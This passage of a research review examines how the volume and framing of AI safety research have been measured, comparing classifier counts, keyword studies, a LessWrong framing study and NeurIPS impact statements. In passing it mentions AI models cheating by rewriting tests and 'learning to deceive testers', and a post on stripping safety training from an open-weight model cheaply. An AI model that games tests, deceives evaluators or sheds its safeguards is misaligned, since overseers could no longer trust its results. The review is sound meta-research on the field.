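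The recent shares are more reliable than the growth multiples. The share rose 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%, but the 0.3% is based on only nine papers. The Wilson interval for nine papers out of 2,701 is 0.18% to 0.63%, so the rise could be anywhere from 13-fold to 48-fold. The growth multiple is also sensitive to labelling errors in 2019. If the model missed nine safety papers that year, the true growth is half as large, whereas nine missed papers in 2026 would change almost nothing.

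The 2026 figure also leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. This probably has little effect on the figure, because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

### How far the two counts confirm each other

The two columns of shares are strikingly close, but they aren't independent evidence.

The two corpora mostly contain the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 40,885 of the 69,290 papers in Silva's corpus, or 59%. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, both corpora contain exactly the same number of papers from these conferences.

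Both studies also used DeepSeek models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone. Silva used V4.1 Flash, which is closely related to the model used for the three-conference count. If these models tend to label a paper as safety research whenever its abstract mentions harmful outputs, both counts contain the same error.

The categories are nearly identical too. Both studies label their safety class "frontier & misalignment", and most of the subfields match, including rare ones such as AI welfare and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them). Silva adapted the subfields from published research agendas, and the other count may have drawn on the same agendas.

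The agreement therefore shows that DeepSeek models produce roughly these totals when given roughly this definition, but not that careful human readers would. Silva also reran a sample on another developer's model, which is better evidence, although that model followed the same instructions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the state of AI, provides a more independent check, based on a keyword search. It lists 276 papers on "security and safety" in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025 across six conferences (AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). Dividing by Silva's totals for the same conferences gives shares of about 3.2%, 4.4% and 4.0%. The share still jumps in 2024, though by less, but it falls in 2025 instead of rising.

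Part of the reason may be that Stanford HAI counts transparency and explainability as a separate subject, which probably includes some of the interpretability research in Silva's safety class. The keywords may also miss newer vocabulary. The safest conclusion is that safety's share rose sharply in 2024, since estimates of later growth depend more on the method.

### Which kinds of safety research grew

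The two DeepSeek counts differ on what the early safety papers studied. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and the closely related subfield of monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while papers that attack or constrain models rose from 18% to 60%.

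A rule about borderline cases probably explains much of this. Silva classifies attacks on narrow image models as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. Most adversarial research in 2020 dealt with images, so little of it would count as safety under Silva's rule. The model used for the three-conference count seems to have included more of it. It assigned 298 papers to adversarial robustness, compared with 127 in Silva's count, which covers more venues but fewer years. Silva's rule for interpretability has the opposite effect. Silva counts research that gives general insight into how models represent or reason as safety even if it uses toy models, which would include early papers with no stated connection to frontier AI.

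There are so few early papers that a handful of such decisions can reverse a ranking. Silva's 56% for 2020 is 19 papers out of 34. The three-conference count has 26 safety papers for that year and 105 for 2020 to 2022. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, and any early ranking is provisional.

The same problem affects Silva's claim that agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers went from six to about eight, and the share fell because the rest of safety research grew much faster.

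The two accounts are compatible from 2023 onwards, because interpretability can be the largest single subfield and still lose share to several others combined. Over all years it is the largest in both counts, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers in one and 761 of 2,182 in the other. A few people could settle what happened before 2023 by hand-labeling the fewer than 300 early papers from both counts under one set of rules.

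Neither count includes much research on the dangers most prominent in public warnings. Silva's has 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety class, on controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The three-conference count has 101, or 4.3%. Its two extra years, 2019 and 2026, explain some of the difference, and so do the categories. Silva puts 91 papers in a separate subfield for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and only 11 under tests for dangerous capabilities. The other count lacks that subfield and has 55 papers on dangerous capabilities. Much of the research on these topics is never presented at a conference.

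### What a broader definition does to the trend

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, used a much broader definition. They wanted to show that AI research neglects the harms of deskilling, when people lose abilities that they hand over to AI, and addiction to chatbots. They searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language processing conferences for terms such as "safe", "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak". They also searched for terms on topics such as toxicity, fairness, violence, illegal content, cyberattacks, factual accuracy and mental health.

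They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Factual accuracy and discrimination were the largest subjects. Silva's scheme puts truthfulness under reliability and discrimination under ethics, so the largest subjects in their definition of safety are mostly outside Silva's. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned threats to cognition or mental health.

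The share of papers about safety is uncertain because Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check by hand. They replaced loose search terms with narrower ones, such as "child" with "child abuse", but some false matches surely remain. "Risk", for instance, is also a statistical term for a model's expected error. They say they care more about the general trend than the exact numbers.

The choice of definition affects the trend even more than the level. From 2022 to 2025, safety's share of papers rose sixfold by the narrow definition used in the three-conference count, from 1.0% to 6.1%, and by a third by the broad definition, from 9% to 12%. The broad share was nine times the narrow share in 2022 and twice the narrow share in 2025.

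An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose conferences accept 10,000 papers in 2022, of which 100 are about frontier safety and 800 about older concerns such as fairness and factual accuracy. In 2025 they accept 20,000, with 1,200 on frontier safety and 1,200 on the older concerns. Frontier safety has gone from 1% to 6%, while the broad category has gone from 9% to 12%. The growth of the broad share is a weighted average:

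growth of broad share = w × (growth of frontier share) + (1 − w) × (growth of older share)

Here w is the fraction of the broad category that was frontier safety at the start, 100 out of 900, or 1/9. The frontier share grew by a factor of 6, while the older share fell from 8% to 6%, or 0.75 of its former size. The broad share therefore grew by a factor of 1/9 × 6 + 8/9 × 0.75 = 1.33. It rose by only a third, despite the sixfold rise in frontier safety, because frontier safety started out so small.

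Under a broad definition of safety, the number of papers has grown, but their share of all papers may not have. Stanford HAI's category of "responsible AI" covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. The number of such papers at the six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. But at the four general conferences among them, these papers made up about 8% of all papers in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. The share at AAAI fell from around 13% to 8% in the last year, a drop sudden enough to suggest that something besides researchers' interests may have changed.

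A narrow definition can also make safety research appear to grow. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 has moved from Silva's reliability class into the safety class while doing much the same kind of research. The whole field shifted from images to language, so many papers may have entered the safety class this way.

Silva's own figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. Without the papers from the groups that attack, constrain or test models for threats, the number of safety papers rises from 28 in 2020 to about 510 in 2025, or from 0.4% to 2.5% of all papers. The switch to language models could therefore account for a good part of the 13-fold growth, but the share would still have grown sixfold even if none of the removed research counted as safety.

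### Different definitions, different papers

Silva also compared labels for 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified using a broad definition of safety, which includes robustness, uncertainty and all explainability research. Silva's model gave the same label to 81% of the papers they had labelled as ethics, but to only 27% of the 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety.

The other safety papers went to reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) and ethics (10%). The reliability papers reflect a real difference of opinion about the field. Silva notes that many of the general machine learning papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, which seems to be why they were counted as safety papers. One example is "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error but avoids actions that its data don't cover well.

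The two studies reach similar totals, though they largely count different papers. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, or 2.8% of the 102,329 they collected. Silva counted 2,182, or 3.1% of a smaller corpus.

Counts of the wider literature also depend on the definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. No authoritative definition existed, so ETO wrote its own, aiming to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security.

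Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) made ETO's first estimate widely known. Safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide, 5% of AI research by American authors and 1% of AI research by Chinese authors. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The number published each year grew by 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was also growing quickly.

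The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%, implying a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI, roughly 10% of AI research in English, implying a total of nearly two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%.

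The change from 2% to nearly 3% does not reliably show growth. Between the two versions, the American share of safety articles dropped from 30% to 21% and the implied number of American articles fell, even though the newer version covers later years, when more articles were published. ETO had revised its records of authors' institutions in between, so at least some of the difference between the versions comes from the database.

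ETO's share is also lower than the conference shares because its total includes journal papers that apply AI to medicine and many other fields.

| Count | What it includes | Where | How papers are labelled | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | Frontier systems and misalignment | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | DeepSeek model | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026) |
| Silva | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, plus interpretability | Ten conferences | DeepSeek models | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |
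| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Also fairness, toxicity, illegal content, factual accuracy, mental health | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, language processing conferences | Keywords | About 9% (2022) to about 12% (2025) |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI: privacy, fairness, transparency, security, safety | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Keywords | About 8%, flat from 2019 to 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Frontier safety plus robustness, uncertainty and explainability | 12 conferences, with some workshops | Keywords, then a Gemini model | 2.8% (2020 to 2025 together) |
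| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | Scholarly articles in English | Trained classifier | About 2% (2018 to 2023 together) |

### How wide the safety literature can be

There is a serious case for defining AI safety broadly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons. To see what the field contained, they searched two large databases of scholarly research for papers that mention AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They read the abstracts and then the full texts, removing papers that had no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 of the 2,783.

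They sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each one addresses. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when the training labels are wrong or the images are blurred. The next largest was about a lack of monitoring, which includes much interpretability research. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, contains the research closest to fears of losing control, such as whether an AI system would let people correct it, or what happens when a system can modify its own code.

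Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering practice, such as the methods that keep aircraft and medicines safe. Their review supports this for journal articles and conference papers up to November 2023, when they ran the search, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The search word "robust" was bound to bring in research on noise, and the databases leave out most preprints and online forums, where much of the research on losing control of AI appears. The search also predates the 2024 jump.

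An older count, by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) in *AI safety*, was broader still. They wrote separate database searches for 11 areas, including AI ethics, AI policy, explainability, fairness and reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in its goal instead of doing the intended task). They adjusted the searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, which checks precision but doesn't show how many relevant papers they missed.

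They found rapid growth from 2015 to 2019, mostly in research on interpretability and explainability. AI policy had almost no papers before 2018. They counted papers but didn't report them as a share of all AI research, so the growth partly reflects the boom in AI as a whole. Their definition also covered much ordinary applied research. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and decision trees and fuzzy logic were among the most common techniques.

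Juric and colleagues put the search terms for existential risk and superintelligence under AI ethics. Six years later, Silva's definition of safety would clearly include papers on these subjects.

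## Has the way researchers describe risk changed, as well as the amount they write?

There is much less evidence about changes in how researchers describe risk than about growth in how much they write. Most studies compare groups, such as safety and ethics researchers or companies and universities, and find large differences. Few follow the same kind of text over several years. Safety papers seem to mention harm to people about as rarely now as they did in 2020. On one internet forum, discussion moved from speculative dangers towards present ones after ChatGPT's release. Researchers have also come to write about AI systems in more human terms.

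Differences between groups still matter for the trend, because a group that grows faster than the others can shift the field's average even if no group changes how it describes risk.

### Harm to people in safety and ethics abstracts

The second labelling model in Silva's study recorded whether each abstract's authors mention any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They do so in 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts (11.3%) and 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (77.8%). This label is fairly reliable, since labels from another developer's model agreed with it at a kappa of 0.70.

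The codebook accounts for part of the gap. It defines ethics research by such harms, so a high figure for ethics is almost guaranteed. It also excludes general references to "harmful content" or to catastrophe, so an abstract that describes a risk of human extinction and no other harm counts as not mentioning harm to people. This suits Silva's purpose of finding out whose injuries the field attends to, and in particular whether it attends to harm to Black communities. But the 11.3% figure is only the share of safety abstracts that describe a concrete injury to someone, and it does not measure how many safety researchers care about people.

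Of the four invented abstracts used earlier to test the methods, the test-rewriting paper and the jailbreak paper would get a "no". The first describes models cheating and the second describes safeguards failing, but neither mentions anyone being harmed. The sceptical paper would get a "yes" because it mentions job applicants.

The labelling model also recorded the vocabulary each abstract uses for harm. Of the safety abstracts, 37% describe no harm, 8.8% use ethics vocabulary, alone or mixed with safety vocabulary, and a little over half use only safety vocabulary. In Entman's terms, the safety and ethics literatures define the problem differently. The most common harm terms in safety abstracts include "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which describe what a model does or what someone does to it, while those in ethics abstracts include "bias", "unfair", "groups" and "social",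 which concern the people affected.

The evidence in safety and ethics papers differs in the same way. Safety papers rely on automated metrics in 93.8% of cases and on data from human participants in 1.1%, compared with 68.5% and 9.8% for ethics papers. A team that has only run a benchmark has no injured person to describe, so the difference in method probably explains some of the difference in wording.

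Safety researchers also differ a good deal among themselves.

| Kind of safety research | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) | 113 | 5% |
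| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing | 13 | 46% |

The overall share of papers that mention harm to people barely moved, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. Silva takes this as a sign that the field grew more than thirtyfold without paying more attention to people. That may be right, but the earlier figure covers only 160 papers, about 17 of which mention such harm. The Wilson interval for 17 out of 160 runs from 6.7% to 16.4%, so these data are consistent with the true share having risen by two thirds or fallen by nearly a third.

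A steady average can also hide a change. After 2020, safety research shifted from understanding models, where authors almost never mention harm to people, towards attacking and constraining them, where authors mention it more often. If each kind of research had kept the rate in the table, this shift would have raised the overall share from roughly 5% in 2020 to roughly 11% in 2025. The share stayed flat, so authors within each kind of research might now mention harm to people less often than they used to. But there are only 17 early papers, so the flat share could also be due to chance.

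The effect of growth is much clearer when safety and ethics papers are counted together. Suppose each group had mentioned harm to people at its six-year average rate throughout. In 2020, when ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by about nine to one, about 71% of the combined abstracts would have mentioned it. By 2025, when safety papers were slightly ahead, the share would have fallen to about 44%, although neither group had changed how it writes. This composition effect is probably the largest change in framing that Silva's data support. The gap between safety and ethics abstracts is a difference between groups rather than a change over time.

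### Safety and ethics researchers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They first looked for the words that most distinguished the two groups. Words about disparity, injustice and facial recognition stood out in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophe, backdoor attacks and unfamiliar inputs stood out in the safety papers.

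One of the two authors then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts, in random order, and gave each up to three categories of risk and of remedy. The fields shared several subjects, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but often framed them differently. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that someone can be held responsible for a failure, whereas safety researchers want explanations that help prevent it. Safety papers on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, mostly deal with misuse, while the ethics papers deal more with accountability.

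These are differences between groups, and the categories sharpen them because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote a separate list of risks for each field before coding the papers. They then coded every paper again using both lists to find overlaps. One person did all the coding, so there is no agreement score to measure how closely another reader would have matched those overlaps.

They also looked for change over time, using a cruder method. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector, and they calculated the average cosine similarity between every safety paper and every ethics paper from the same year. This average rose over the years. To see which group was moving, they compared each year's papers with the average of the whole opposite corpus. The safety papers moved towards the ethics average more than the ethics papers moved towards the safety average.

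This could mean that safety researchers are adopting the concerns of ethics researchers, but there are other explanations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more alike in recent years. Both fields have also turned to studying language models, so their abstracts now share a subject and its vocabulary. The list of organisations includes policy institutes such as RAND, and if these supplied more of the recent safety papers, similarity would rise without any laboratory researcher writing differently. Similarity between vectors reflects subject, style and frame together, so the result is evidence that the language changed but only weak evidence that the frames did.

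Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors in which each shared paper adds a link, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. They labelled authors as safety, ethics or mixed by counting keywords in their papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher. For ethics researchers, the figure is 68.2%.

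The separation is real but easy to overstate, because the 83.1% figure excludes authors with the mixed label, whose papers contain keywords from both lists. They make up a little over half of the 4,564 authors. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of this concentration therefore comes from co-authorship in general, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

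Distance in the co-authorship network is a better measure of the divide between safety and ethics researchers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so the ethics side is itself loosely connected. At seven links, the gap between mixed pairs and pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

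Roytburg and Miller pooled the years from 2020 to 2025, so their network shows a difference between groups but can't show a trend. It also doesn't measure frames directly. It does help explain how two vocabularies for similar problems can persist, since people tend to pick up terms from their co-authors. It also gives a reason to expect composition effects, because new safety researchers mostly join a group that already has its own way of describing harm.

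### Companies and universities

Where researchers work also affects which dangers they write about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model helped identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability and sorted these into eight kinds. To avoid counting joint papers twice, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

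Safety in this broad sense made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12% at the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities. A separate keyword search covered subjects that matter once people use a system. After credit was divided, there were 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

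| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and other effects on behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect the risks of deployed systems. Their data support this for misinformation and medicine. But companies write proportionally twice as much as universities about factual errors, which annoy paying customers, and proportionally the same amount about effects on behaviour. The keyword lists are also short. The behaviour list includes terms such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", and would miss a paper about users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot if the paper used other words.

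Most of these findings are differences between groups, and they concern subjects more than frames. Two of the claims are about change over time. One is that companies now give bias a smaller share of their attention. The other, from Strauss and colleagues, is that companies increasingly frame bias as a matter of the model's personality, to fix before release, rather than as a pattern of unequal errors that appears when people use the system. That would be a shift in both the cause and the remedy, and a codebook based on Entman's elements could test for it. Strauss and colleagues support the claim with a handful of examples and don't measure the shift.

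Changes in what companies publish also make it harder to track them through their papers. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If a company stops publishing its work on deployed products, its remaining papers will describe risk differently, even if its researchers' work has not changed.

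### A change of frame on an internet forum

The most direct measurement of a change in how people frame AI risk comes from outside the conferences, on the internet forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, founded the forum, and its users have argued about the dangers of AI for over a decade. Researchers collected 884 posts with the forum's tags for AI risk and alignment, written between November 2021 and November 2023, a year on each side of ChatGPT's release.

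The researchers started by reading. A topic model sorted the posts and comments into 108 topics, and they chose two whose activity seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. From the most upvoted texts in these topics, they described two frames:

- **Abstract risk**: a future system brings about a disaster through its own agency, as when a superintelligence pursues a harmless-sounding goal and kills everyone along the way. Authors argue for this mostly by reasoning.
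- **Tangible risk**: people misuse systems that already exist. Authors argue for this mostly with demonstrations. One post reported that fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, for less than $200, removed the safety training from an open-weight model.

Each frame combines a view of who causes the harm, when it happens, and what kind of evidence counts. These combinations fit the forum of 2022 fairly well but fit newer research badly. In the invented test-rewriting paper, the models cheat through their own agency, as in the abstract frame, but the evidence is an experiment on existing models, as in the tangible frame. Much current safety research mixes the two frames in this way.

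To label all the posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each frame. A small language model turned the posts and sentences into vectors, after cutting long posts into pieces and averaging the results. The score of a post on each frame was

score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest example sentence) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32)

The closest sentence gets more weight so that one strong match counts for more than a vague resemblance to every sentence. Suppose a post has a closest match of 0.50 and an average of 0.20 on the tangible frame, and a closest match of 0.40 and an average of 0.30 on the abstract frame. Its tangible score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41, and its abstract score is 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37. The post counts as tangible, and its "tangible lean" is the difference, 0.04.

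Three people then labelled 40 of the posts independently and settled their differences by discussion. The program matched the agreed labels on 34 posts (85%). Before discussion, any two labellers had agreed 80.1% of the time, with a multi-coder kappa of 0.615. The program therefore did about as well as a single careful reader. With only 40 posts, though, the confidence interval for the 85% figure runs from 71% to 93%.

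After ChatGPT's release, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. Because many posts mixed both frames, the researchers preferred the lean to a simple count, and they kept only the 55% of posts whose winning score was at least 0.35. The average lean of these posts rose by 0.044, or 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a typical post after the release was more tangible than about two thirds of the posts before it. The effect around GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.45. Every post from after GPT-4 also comes after ChatGPT, so the GPT-4 result adds little independent confirmation.

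The most serious of several reasons for caution is that at least one of the example sentences for the tangible frame mentions jailbreaking ChatGPT by name. Nobody could write about ChatGPT before its release, so later posts had an extra way to score as tangible. An abstract argument that used ChatGPT as an illustration would have moved towards the tangible frame. The researchers could test this by replacing "ChatGPT" with a neutral word in both the posts and the examples.

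The cut-off of 0.35 is also based on little evidence. They chose it because the program's mistakes clustered among low scores, but the validation sample contained only six mistakes, three of which had scores below 0.25.

It is also unclear who changed. The researchers report that up to 94% of authors wrote posts of both kinds, and infer that the community rebalanced its attention without splitting into camps. That figure is hard to reconcile with a collection in which 454 authors wrote about 900 posts, since an author needs at least two posts to have written both kinds. It also comes from a setting that includes the most ambiguous posts, and it fell to 2.3% among the clearest ones. Even if many authors used both frames, that wouldn't show that the same people wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. The release brought many newcomers to the subject, who may have had more practical worries.

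With these reservations, the study shows a change in framing over time, which few of the others do. But forum users differ from conference authors. In a 2023 survey of LessWrong users, the median age was 29 and only 56.5% worked in computing. Users choose to be there, often because they already worry about AI, and other users vote their posts up or down. Conference authors write for reviewers and have to report a result. Some people do both, but a shift on the forum can at most suggest where to look for a shift in the research literature.

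### What researchers praise, and how they describe models

Some changes in framing appear in how researchers justify their work, even when they never mention danger. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated how researchers justified each project, which qualities they praised and whether they considered possible harm. Researchers connected their project to a need in society in 15% of the papers and discussed its potential for harm in 1%. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which describes the same research, counts 67 values that researchers promote. Performance is the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency.

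This design could in principle reveal a change, since it compares two pairs of years a decade apart. Birhane and colleagues emphasise a change in who wrote the papers, as the ties between highly cited papers and technology companies or elite universities grew closer. The data could hardly show a change in how often papers discussed harm, because a rate of 1% leaves almost no room for a decline and 100 papers are too few to detect a small rise. The sample also consists only of highly cited papers, which are not typical of the field. The study is most useful as a baseline for how rarely influential authors wrote about the harm their work might do before conferences began to ask them about it in 2020.

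Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They reduced the list to ten values and hand-labelled one sentence from each of 1,032 abstracts. They used some of these sentences to build a word list for each value and others to test the lists, which scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The lists outperformed a language model given only a few examples on at least five of the values, although models and prompting have improved since.

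In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. The change is not specific to risk, since only two of the ten values concern ethics or effects on society, and at least five of the seven that rose are qualities such as performance, novelty or ease of use. Longer abstracts would produce the same pattern, because they have more room to mention each value.

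Research on the weaknesses of language models is closer to the subject of risk. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova and colleagues (2025) used keywords, a language model and clustering to find 14,648 papers on the limitations of large language models among about 250,000 from arXiv and the main archive of language-processing research. The number of these papers grew even faster than research on language models as a whole, and they came to make up over 30% of it. Reasoning failures were the most common subject, followed by poor generalisation, hallucination, bias and security.

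The mix of subjects stayed fairly stable over time in the language-processing archive, but on arXiv it shifted towards security, alignment and hallucination. The arXiv shift is a change in which subjects get attention, and it doesn't show that researchers describe a given weakness differently.

The last of these studies measures framing without asking about topics at all. In *AnthroScore* (2024), Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues tested how far writers present AI systems as human. Their program hides the word for the system in a sentence and asks a language model what could fill the gap. In "___ wants to please its users", a human pronoun fits fairly well. In "we trained ___ on two million images", "it" fits better. The score is

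score = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0 means the sentence is equally likely to treat the system as a person or as a thing, and a positive score means it treats the system more like a person. The scores matched people's judgements of how human a description sounded. Cheng and colleagues found that scores rose steadily across 15 years of research papers and were highest in papers about language models.

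This is the best evidence here that the framing of research papers has changed, and not just their subject. The change matters for risk because human-like wording often implies what caused a behavior. "The model learned to deceive its testers" puts the cause in the model, whereas "the training procedure rewarded answers that misled the testers" puts it in a decision by the developers. The same experiment could support either sentence, but they suggest different remedies.

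Authors use human-like wording for helpful assistants as well as for scheming ones, so a rise in it wouldn't necessarily mean that authors see more danger. Papers about language models also score highest for such wording, so the average would rise as they make up more of the field, even if authors on every subject kept writing the same way. To separate this effect from a real change in wording, researchers would have to compare papers on the same subject, preferably by the same authors, in different years.

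## What can peer reviews, impact statements and talks show that papers do not?

Authors decide whether to mention a danger in a paper, and most don't. Peer reviews, impact statements and talks can contain concerns that never appear in an abstract. Reviewers raise problems that authors may have preferred to pass over, and authors write about harm in impact statements because a conference requires it. In talks, senior researchers can choose a message for a large audience without having to satisfy a referee. But these texts are harder to compare from year to year, because conference organisers keep changing the rules and forms for them.

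### When NeurIPS made every author discuss harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and the organisers said they would reject no paper because of it alone. The rule was an outside change that reached everyone at once, so analysts can treat it as a natural experiment and compare what people wrote with and without it. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), much of the research was probably well advanced when the organisers announced the rule. The rule can't have changed many projects, and researchers' opinions about AI are unlikely to have shifted much in the same few months.

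Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. In 185 papers (10%), the authors had opted out, typically by writing that the section was "not applicable". Of the short statements, 74 were ambiguous. They counted 45 of these as opt-outs, and other choices would have put the opt-out rate between 7% and 11%.

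About 90% of authors wrote something. Birhane and colleagues found a discussion of potential harm in 1% of the highly cited papers they studied from before the rule. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since some authors in 2020 wrote only about benefits, but the gap is so wide that the rule must explain most of it.

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The great majority had written their impact statement in less than two hours, and just under half in less than one. The median statement was 138 words long. The shortest was two words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337. About a quarter of authors in theory and optimisation opted out, against 2% in applications.

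Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in impact statements to see whether authors emphasised benefits or harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" appeared 3.6 times. The researchers call this a crude measure, and some authors were probably just repeating the organisers' instructions, which asked for "both positive and negative outcomes".

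Nanayakkara and her co-authors read impact statements in random order and developed categories as they read, stopping at 300, when new statements added little. They then counted how many statements mentioned each kind of impact.

| Kind of impact | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
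| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Four of the top six categories are technical qualities, which authors mostly listed as benefits. None of the eleven is about loss of control, misaligned goals or catastrophe, though a few authors may have raised these topics, not enough to form a category. Authors wrote about bias and privacy even though they had unlimited room and were told to discuss harm. This rules out a lack of space or of a request to discuss harm as the explanation for the near-absence of frontier safety from 2020 abstracts.

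In 64.3% of the statements, authors said who might be affected, including people who would benefit and other researchers. They indicated who should deal with the possible harms in only 24%.

The word "bias" in these statements is also hard for programs to interpret, because some authors used it for discrimination and others for a technical error in an estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell which was meant. One team, for example, warned that if its method for cleaning up images failed, it could cause "biases or failures" in later systems. Ashurst and colleagues counted 641 uses of "bias" and "biases" across all the statements and took them as a sign of concern with fairness, but that count surely includes some uses that had nothing to do with it.

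### What was left after the rule became a checklist

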